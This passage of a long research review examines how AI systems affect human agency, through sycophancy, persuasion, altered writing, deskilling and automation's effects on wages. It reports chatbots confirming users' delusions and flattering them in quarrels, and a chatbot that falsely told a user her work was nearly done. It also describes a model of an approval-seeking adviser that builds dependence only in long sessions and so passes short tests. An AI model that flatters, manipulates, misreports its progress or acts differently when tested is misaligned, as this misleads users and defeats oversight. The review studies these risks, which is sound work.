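Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would still be 76,000 conversations daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and roughly 5 per cent of those about health or about society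 and culture. In software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use, the figure was below 1 per cent.

When users' beliefs were at risk, Claude usually agreed with what they already suspected and seldom invented anything. In some cases it replied "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that relatives or intelligence services were following them. When users' actions were at risk, it often wrote complete scripts, including romantic messages with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

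Some conversations also contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and in some cases had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, the user had acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. But at rates this low, even occasional mistakes by the rating model could make the figures too high.

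The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. It also rose within the most personal topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the rise. However, the rise does not show that more capable models disempower people more, because there are other possible explanations. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as models made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people may have sent ratings to complain about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

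Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This was true even when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, probably because many noticed and regretted it.

The study covers one company's chatbot. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not tell whether someone who thought the police were watching him had believed it for years. They also could not tell what he would have come to believe without Claude, which would take an experiment to find out.

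### Flattery and quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people each discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person to a version that sided with the user or one that did not. People whose chatbot sided with them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

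In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.6 to 2.1 points on people's belief that they were in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 points on their willingness to make amends. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human made a significant difference to these measures. A notice that the adviser is an AI would therefore probably do little to protect users.

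In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest that the effect arose because the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and was less likely to consider their point of view.

Flattery was also common among the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, which endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers took 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that each writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. Several of these models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may flatter less.

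The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. They also compared two chatbots, so some of the difference may be due to the blunter one talking people into apologies they did not owe. Even so, the result matters for authenticity, because a person's view of her own conduct depended partly on a setting she had not chosen and could not see.

### Persuasion by volume

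Flattery strengthens opinions people already hold, but AI systems can also change them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human experts argue for the same British policies in text conversations. The experts included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and earned more if they persuaded more. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

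In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p, and an AI system increased it by about 21p.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They produced 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed an AI system down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

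The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could barely tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had lied. Changing one's mind after learning 37 relevant facts could be the reasonable response, but people were giving weight to reasons they had no time to check, some of which were false.

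Most of the effect wore off. Among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation therefore has only a small lasting effect on most people, but these experiments do not show the effect of many conversations.

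### Writing that says something else

An AI system can change what people say without changing what they think. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot, and 28 of these used it lightly. According to The News International's *Is AI changing how we think?*, heavy users were 69 per cent more likely to give a neutral answer and used pronouns half as often. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as other participants were with theirs.

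Access to the chatbot was randomly assigned, but participants chose how much to use it. Those who let it do the writing may have been people with no strong view about money, who might have written neutral essays anyway.

A second part of the study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three language models revise them using the expert feedback the students had received. The models changed the meaning more than the students had in their own revisions, and they pushed the essays in a common direction. This happened even when the researchers asked the models only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. A model turned this into an argument for waiting until the country could introduce them efficiently and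 "truly reap their advantages".

A student who submitted that version without reading it closely would experience what Sharma and colleagues call a distortion of action, because her beliefs and values would be unchanged but the essay would not express them. She could prevent this by checking the revision, but a person who asks only for grammar corrections has little reason to check whether her conclusion has changed.

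### Why approval can reward these effects

A company can build a flattering chatbot without intending to. In a common training method, people choose the reply they prefer from each pair. The company trains a second model, called a *preference model*, to predict their choices, and then trains the chatbot to write replies that the preference model scores highly. If people slightly prefer replies that agree with them, training will tend to produce more agreement. The raters also judge a reply soon after reading it, before anyone has followed it and seen harmful results, such as the loss of a friend.

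People seem to prefer flattering replies. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated them about 9 per cent higher in quality in both the imagined disputes and the live chats of the 2025 version. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave the flattery in.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit these replies from a chatbot, for example a firm verdict on a moral question that the user should settle for herself. They generated 32 replies to each conversation and used the model to select the best. The share of selected replies that were disempowering hardly changed as the model was given more replies to choose from, whereas it would have risen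 if the model had favoured them.

That preference model didn't encourage disempowerment or reliably discourage it, so the evidence that approval training causes these harms is incomplete. Companies also train chatbots on written principles, which may counteract users' preference for agreement. The risk is probably greater when a company trains directly on users' thumbs-up ratings, because users gave those more often to the worrying conversations.

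### Losing control to an adviser

A chatbot that advises someone for years might have more to gain from making her dependent than one that answers a single question. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies this possibility with a mathematical model of an AI system that can only give advice. Although the user can always ignore the advice, which makes the system look safe, she may get out of the habit of doing so.

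Let *ε* be the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. Each message builds reliance by some amount *η*, and reliance fades at a rate *δ*. After one more round, the share is

*ε*′ = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

If a driver starts out ignoring her navigation system, with *η* = 0.10 and *δ* = 0.05, she follows it 10 per cent of the time after one round and 54 per cent after ten, eventually levelling off at two-thirds.

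Oberman measures a user's power by the result she can guarantee whatever the adviser says. If the adviser began working against her after ten rounds, she could count on taking her own route only 46 per cent of the time. If the adviser can recommend anything she could have done herself, relying on it more never increases what she can guarantee and often reduces it. Her goals stay the same, so she loses agency but not authenticity. Oberman leaves changes in what people want to future work.

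Suppose an AI adviser's reward is the person's approval in each round. It can answer her questions, or it can send messages that make her more reliant on it, which increases its total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's worked example, the strategy that earns the most approval never builds reliance in a 15-round session, but does in a 16-round session. A company could therefore test an adviser in short sessions, find nothing wrong and release it into long relationships where it behaves differently.

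Checking how far each message steers the user doesn't solve the problem either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what she would have done anyway. A fixed cap on the adviser's influence limits how much of her guarantee she can lose, and erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice she has already followed.

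The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured *η* or *δ* for a real chatbot. It also assumes that people either follow advice or act as if they had never heard it, which leaves out a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Because the model measures what a driver could guarantee against the worst possible adviser, it records a loss even if the actual adviser is honest and gets her home sooner. That measure is reasonable for someone who objects to being in another's power, but someone who cares only about results loses nothing until the adviser misuses its position.

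### Whether users can tell

People who use chatbots every day often believe they have gained agency. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025, mostly through long interviews in their homes and offices. Google funded the study and employs several of the researchers. Charmaine, a participant in Singapore, said emails drafted with AI had won her higher pay and respect from male colleagues. Another participant, Koh, had learned enough from AI about services for an autistic son to question the clinicians.

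Users cared more about these perceived gains than about errors. Rhonda, a business owner in the United States, asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she believed it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

The sample consists of people who had kept using chatbots, so anyone who had tried one and felt worse off was unlikely to be in it. Beacock and colleagues warn that some gains may be illusory or may not last. Their results help explain why people continue to use AI, but they don't show whether it has given people more control over their lives.

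A user's own report is good evidence about things she can check, such as whether a door closes after a chatbot helped her fix it. Her report is much weaker evidence about whether her beliefs have been distorted, because a false belief feels true to the person who holds it. The Claude users who had apparently adopted false beliefs tended to approve of the conversations.

An outside observer can be wrong too. Angela, one of the Americans in the study, called her chatbot a "big sister" and relied on it for advice about grief, work and men. She credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. A model using Sharma and colleagues' scale might well flag these conversations as risky, since she had handed over much of her judgement to the chatbot. But her partner may have been as bad as she thought, and the chatbot may have helped her do what she had wanted to do for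 years.

To find out more, a researcher could draw on Christman's test of authenticity and show Angela how the same chatbot responds to someone who describes the same partner but wants to stay. If it praises that decision just as warmly, she may begin to doubt her own. If she still thinks she was right to leave, her approval is much better evidence than before.

### The European ban on manipulation

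Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act has banned AI systems that distort people's decisions through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

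The ban covers techniques that have the *effect* of distorting behaviour as well as those with that aim, so a company cannot escape it merely by denying the aim. But the word "purposefully" is hard to apply to flattery that emerged unplanned from training. The ban rightly does not cover open persuasion with accurate arguments. It also does not cover most voluntary deference, even when people ask a chatbot for permission to make everyday decisions. A recent bereavement or divorce can make someone easy to influence, but the clause on vulnerability does not name either.

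The requirement of significant harm keeps the law from banning ordinary advertising, but it also excludes many small losses. If a chatbot persuades a million people that they need not apologise to a friend, few of them will have suffered harm that a court would call significant. Harm to a particular person is also difficult to prove. A regulator could use an experiment like Cheng and colleagues' to show that a flattering chatbot changes decisions on average, but a woman who never made up with her sister could hardly prove that she would have done so without the chatbot.

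## Effects on skill and persistence

An AI system can make a person less able to act without it even if it doesn't change her beliefs or values. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process partly because they think human operators are unreliable, but they leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, and an operator who has watched for years has had little practice at running the process by hand. She also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge pointed out that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by doing it, and that the next generation would not have their skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending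 on training, because their operators practise least.

*Deskilling* means losing a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. The next generation of operators that Bainbridge described never learned the skill, which some writers on medical training call *never-skilling*. Both can reduce human agency, but the evidence that AI interferes with learning is much stronger than the evidence that it erodes skills people already have.

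### Learning with AI

Randomised trials give the best support for a causal claim, and one took place in ordinary school lessons. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of two GPT-4 chatbots at a high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Some students practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*).

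Once the researchers took the chatbots away, students who had practised with GPT Base got grades 17 per cent lower than students who had never had a chatbot. Bastani and colleagues think these students had used it as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely avoided the harm, although both versions used GPT-4, so the difference came from how people had set the model up, as one would expect from premise 3. A tutor should do more than avoid harm, though, since a textbook does that too. The trial also covered one subject at one school, and its four sessions were too few to show what a student loses by using a chatbot for years.

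Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. They randomly assigned people in the United States to solve fraction problems alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right. A third experiment used reading comprehension questions. The results on the final three questions were:

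| Experiment | People analysed | Correct: had AI / worked alone | Skipped: had AI / worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers even if they could not do fractions. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had the AI. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people beforehand with three easy problems, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the gap in skipping problems was not. The evidence that AI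 reduces persistence therefore comes mainly from the flawed first experiment and a small one about reading.

Even the gap in correct answers may have arisen because people who worked alone learned more by practising on every earlier problem, rather than because anyone lost a skill. Missing that practice still harms people who are trying to learn.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who worked alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this result doesn't establish that hints are harmless. The 12 per cent who said they had not used it at all solved 89 per cent. They had done almost the same thing as the control group, so their higher score suggests that they were better at fractions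 or keener from the start, and that the three easy screening problems had not revealed this. The people who asked for hints may have been keener too.

### Experienced doctors

Evidence about people who already have a skill is weaker, because most of it comes from comparing their performance before and after AI arrived. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval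 1.6 to 10.5).

Poland suspended its screening programme at the same time, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, hurried work or a change in the patients would explain the drop in detection, both with and without AI, at least as well as deskilling does.

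*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a further objection that the doctors did not find significantly fewer adenomas per colonoscopy or fewer advanced ones. The objection is fair for advanced adenomas, where the averages were almost identical. But the average number of all adenomas fell from 0.54 to 0.43, so it is uncertain whether the doctors were finding fewer overall.

A later study found no clear decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period of using AI, over 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors did better while using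 the AI, but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards. The results do not rule out deskilling, because the range of uncertainty for experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The evidence on inexperienced doctors is also limited, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years at a hospital that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. The doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline, and those who had been good at it beforehand improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, cautions that it covered a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI system. It is therefore still unclear whether AI deskills experienced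 doctors.

### Essays and brain recordings

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays over three sessions using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. People using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions, and those who moved from ChatGPT to no tool did not fully catch up with the people who had practised without one.

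Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people. They also object that the researchers may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests without clearly explaining how they corrected for chance findings. They add that the preprint gives opposite accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. Weaker connectivity does not necessarily mean less thinking. People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used no tool.

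A simpler problem with the MIT study is that people cannot easily quote sentences they did not write. The ChatGPT users' poor recall shows that the tool had done much of their writing, but not that they had become worse writers. The study is therefore weaker evidence of lost skill than the colonoscopy research, which at least measured how well doctors did their job.

### A year in a cancer clinic

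*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) gives the best description of how a skill might fade, but the weakest support for a causal claim. The researchers spent a year at a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment. Their 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who work out how to target a tumour with radiation and spare the tissue around it) and 8 administrators.

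Planning became 15 per cent faster, and an administrator called the numbers "gold". But a dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's suggestion. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists admitted they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they could still do it, but it took longer than it once had.

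The study had no comparison group, and apart from this informal exercise, the evidence of lost skill was self-reported. Participants also knew that overuse of the AI was a concern, because the researchers had added a software feature that showed what colleagues had decided and why. Their worries are still worth taking seriously, because the hospital's own figures on speed and plan quality would not have revealed the problem.

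### When a lost skill reduces agency

People have given up skills to machines before, and few regret it. Many adults who use calculators could no longer do long division on paper, and drivers with navigation systems seldom read maps. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* compares the evidence that AI causes deskilling with a much larger body of research on earlier technologies, which suggests the opposite.

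Losing a skill is not always a loss of agency. But a lack of regret is weak evidence that agency is intact, since someone who never learned to read a map may not know what she is missing. Calculators do one narrow job very reliably, whereas chatbots can take over reading, writing and reasoning, the abilities people would use to check a chatbot.

A lost skill reduces a person's agency if she needs it for at least one of three purposes:

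- to judge the machine's output;
- to act when the machine is absent;
- to form her own aims.

How much agency a person loses along with a skill depends on how often they need that skill and whether something else can replace it. The machine's benefits may still make the loss worth accepting.

Long division does well on this test. Someone who divides 4,212 by 52 on her phone and gets 810 needs only a rough estimate (4,000 divided by 50 is 80) to notice that she pressed a wrong key. If the battery is dead, she can usually wait. Doing long division also rarely helps people discover what they want from life.

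How much a person needs to be able to read a map depends more on where they go. If their navigation systems fail, a commuter can ask for directions, but a hillwalker in fog who can't read a map may die. A driver also needs to know enough geography to notice if the system is taking her to the wrong Newport. People can also find new places to go by looking at a map, and someone who sees only her route may never learn about a lake two miles away.

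Diagnosis is harder to classify because the doctor has the skill and the patient bears the consequences. A doctor who can no longer diagnose cannot tell when to reject the AI's advice, and cannot diagnose patients when the system is down. But if an AI system becomes far more accurate than any doctor, a doctor's judgement of a single case may only add mistakes, as with the hotel reviews. Patients then need other ways to catch the system's errors, such as comparing its diagnoses with what surgeons later find. Some doctors, though perhaps not all, must keep the skill to make these comparisons and to work when the system fails.

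Writing an argument is the most harmful task to delegate to AI. Someone who cannot build an argument will struggle to find the weak step in one that a chatbot has written, or to notice that the chatbot has changed her conclusion. She will also struggle to argue in a meeting or on a jury. Most importantly, people often find out what they think by trying to defend it, so a person who always starts from a finished draft may adopt its aims without considering others. Delegating a routine letter to a landlord does not raise this problem, because the writer already knows what she wants to say.

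### Agency in education

The test is stricter for children, who do not yet know which skills they will need. Liu and colleagues point out that a person who never masters fractions cannot go on to algebra. A fourteen-year-old who gets a chatbot to do her mathematics may close off engineering as a career before she has thought about it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an "open future", meaning that adults should protect choices children can make only later. On this view, long division may be worth teaching even if adults can safely forget it, provided it helps pupils understand later mathematics.

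Protecting a pupil's future agency can mean limiting her choices now. GPT Tutor withheld answers that many students probably wanted. Teachers often restrict pupils in this way, with good reason when the pupil cannot yet judge what she is giving up. That reason is much weaker for a forty-year-old who wants a quick answer about fractions. Adults who want to learn could choose the restriction themselves, as the gambler did when he had an assistant block betting sites.

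### Preserving skill

Giving hints instead of answers has the best support because Bastani and colleagues tested it in a randomized experiment. But a tutor that gives hints protects students only if they use it, and a student doing homework can open another chatbot instead. Liu and colleagues expect such fixes to help only "at the margins" while AI systems in general keep giving instant answers.

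Practice without the tool is an older idea. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. At the cancer clinic, one specialist made at least one plan a week without AI, and a team bet coffees on who could best predict what the AI would propose. These habits are sensible, but nobody tested whether they worked. The colonoscopy studies give conflicting evidence on whether such practice preserves skill. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so if their skill declined, that much practice did not prevent it. At the hospital with AI in half of its rooms, doctors who similarly alternated between working with and without it showed no decline.

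Practice also takes time that an employer may want for other work. When a physicist at the clinic asked for hours of manual planning, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

Almost nothing is known about effects over many years. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect may have worn off within hours. They cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework retained less. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and they did worse on later supervised tests. Other changes in those years may have contributed.

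Researchers also need to measure how quickly people regain a skill. The dosimetrists who had grown slower could still plan a treatment by hand, and a few weeks of practice might have restored their speed. If so, they could take the task back from the AI fairly easily. A colleague who had trained entirely with the AI might need years to learn to plan by hand.

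## Effects on work, wages and collective influence

The dosimetrists who could still plan a treatment by hand had kept their skill, but a skill gives workers little influence if nobody needs to pay for it. An employer who can replace a worker has less reason to listen to her. A government may also have less reason to listen to its people if it no longer depends on them as taxpayers and soldiers. AI could therefore reduce human agency across society by making people less necessary, even if every user were skilled and well informed.

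### The task model

Economists often treat new technology as something that makes each worker more productive, which tends to raise wages. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, instead describe production as a set of tasks, each of which goes to either people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. This *displacement effect* reduces the share of income that workers receive. But automation also makes goods cheaper, so customers can buy more, and that raises demand for the work people still do. If *Y* is the value of everything an economy produces and *s* is labour's share of it, then

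total wages = *s* × *Y*

Automation lowers labour's share of output and raises output itself. If labour's share falls from 65 to 60 per cent, output has to grow by 8.3 per cent to keep total wages unchanged.

Technology can also raise labour's share of income by creating new tasks that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the *reinstatement effect*. In their model, new tasks always increase both labour's share and the demand for labour. Automation can reduce both, even when it makes the economy more productive.

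A hypothetical workshop shows why the quality of the machine matters. It makes 1,000 chairs a month, and each chair takes ten one-hour tasks at a labour cost of £20 an hour. The workshop then installs a machine that does four of the tasks either 5 per cent or 75 per cent more cheaply than people. The example assumes that the workshop passes the whole saving on to customers and that building and running the machine employs nobody.

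| | People only | Machine 5% cheaper | Machine 75% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per chair | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Price of a chair | £200 | £196 | £140 |
| Wages lost per month | none | £80,000 | £80,000 |
| Customers' savings per month | none | £4,000 | £60,000 |

Both machines eliminate 4,000 hours of work a month. If customers spend their savings on other people's labour at the same wage, that spending replaces 3,000 of those hours with the better machine but only 200 with the mediocre one. The workshop may also sell more chairs at a lower price. To give its workers as many hours as before, it would have to sell 1,667 chairs a month, which is conceivable after a 30 per cent price cut but not after a 2 per cent cut.

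Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for machines that are just good enough for a firm to buy. Workers lose as much as they would to an excellent machine, while customers gain almost nothing. This slightly overstates the contrast, because building and maintaining real machines creates jobs, and a mediocre machine costs more to run.

Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), in *How AI Fails Us*, make a similar point about machines that perform at about human level. A machine does workers the most harm, for the least benefit, when it has just become good enough to replace them. A machine much worse than people replaces hardly anyone, while one that is much better has already replaced the people who did the task, so improving it further only makes the product cheaper. The harm from automation therefore does not grow steadily with capability. If the workshop's mediocre machine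 improved until it was 75 per cent cheaper than people, nobody else would lose a task and the displaced workers would find it easier to get other jobs.

Some historical evidence suggests that the balance between these effects can turn against workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slow employment growth in the three decades before their study to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Siddarth and colleagues report that the two effects roughly cancelled out in the United States between 1947 and 1987. But Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the effects from industry data without observing the tasks themselves, so anything else that lowered labour's share, such as employers' growing market power, could look like automation in their results. The figures also predate chatbots and are evidence about earlier machines.

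### Imitating people

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a person's. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that researchers and companies have put too much effort into this kind of imitation. The better a machine can substitute for workers, the less bargaining power they have, and the more they depend on whoever controls the machine. If AI augments workers instead, its owners still need them, so workers can insist on a share of what it produces.

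Brynjolfsson also expects augmentation to create more value in the long run. He imagines that inventors had automated all the work done in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of pottery and no need to herd sheep, but they would still have lacked nearly everything invented since. This example is less persuasive now that AI systems contribute to research, because a sufficiently capable system might do the inventing as well. His argument about bargaining power, by contrast, becomes stronger as machines need less help.

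Siddarth and colleagues blame three goals of the leading AI companies: to match and surpass people, to build systems that work without human input, and, as a result of these, to put decisions in the hands of a few engineers. Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI, which had a staff of about 150, to develop the language model GPT-3. The group estimates that this was about as much money per employee as the Soviet state planning agency directed in 1975. They prefer projects like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Computers were already better than people at this, and the predictions help medical scientists with work that they still do themselves. But AlphaFold came from DeepMind, one of the companies the group criticises, so a company with those goals can still build tools that augment people.

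The group wrote in 2021, when it was easier to argue that AI wasted money on imitating people badly. Improvements in the systems weaken that complaint but not the one about concentrated power, since a company that owned an excellent substitute for most workers would have more power than one with a poor substitute.

Acemoglu was more cautious in his solo paper *Harms of AI* (2021). He argued that AI could lead to too much automation, push down wages and damage democratic debate, but acknowledged there was no conclusive evidence that these harms were imminent or substantial. He attributed them to how companies were developing and using AI, which would mean that different choices could avoid them.

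### Whether governments can steer innovation

In 2023, Acemoglu and the economists David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed several ways for the United States to encourage AI that favours workers. One was to tax employing people and owning machines more equally. Suppose £4 of the £20 the workshop pays for an hour of work is tax, and its mediocre machine does the same task for £19. If the government abolished the tax, the worker would cost £16 and the workshop would no longer save money by replacing her.

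They also proposed funding more research on tools that complement people. The usual objection is that officials cannot predict what a tool will do to jobs. Spreadsheets replaced much of the arithmetic that clerks did, but also created new kinds of work for accountants and financial analysts. Even after a tool is in use, its effect can be hard to classify. If a coding tool lets one programmer do the work of three, it has augmented her and may have displaced two others.

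This objection is weaker against the tax proposal, because nobody has to predict which tools will help workers. Even a tax on machines would first discourage the automation that saves the least money. A tax of £2 per task would raise the cost of the mediocre machine to £21, more than a person costs, while the better one would cost £7 and the workshop would still buy it. The government would have to replace the revenue lost from lower taxes on wages, though, and a country that taxed machines heavily might lose business to one that did not.

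### What workers want and what has happened to jobs

Workers would like to hand some of their tasks to AI, although economists who favour augmentation sometimes write as if workers wanted to keep them all. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 workers in 104 American occupations about 844 of their job tasks. For 46 per cent of the tasks, workers favoured an AI agent taking over, even after the survey had asked them to consider losing their jobs or enjoying work less. Workers also chose how much human involvement they wanted on a five-point scale, from an AI agent working alone to a task that could not be done without a person. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the most common choice was the middle of the scale, an equal partnership.

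These answers fit the earlier account of delegation, since people who hand over dull tasks may gain time for the ones they care about. But the workers only said what they wanted for individual tasks, and their employers will decide what to buy. If AI takes over paperwork that a worker was glad to give up, her firm may then employ one person instead of two.

The evidence on jobs so far is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a relative fall of 13 per cent in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update put this group's employment 19 per cent below that of its peers, but found no widespread displacement. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that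 chatbots had made no significant difference to earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before companies widely used AI agents, so they are weak evidence about today's systems.

Both findings could be true if firms keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. The average across all workers would then barely change, even as starting a career became much harder. The comparison of young workers is observational, and some of the most exposed occupations, such as programming, had other reasons to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. If AI explains much of the gap, counting jobs may understate the loss of agency, because people who never get a first job in an occupation never acquire the skills to check an AI system's work or take it over.

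### Income without work

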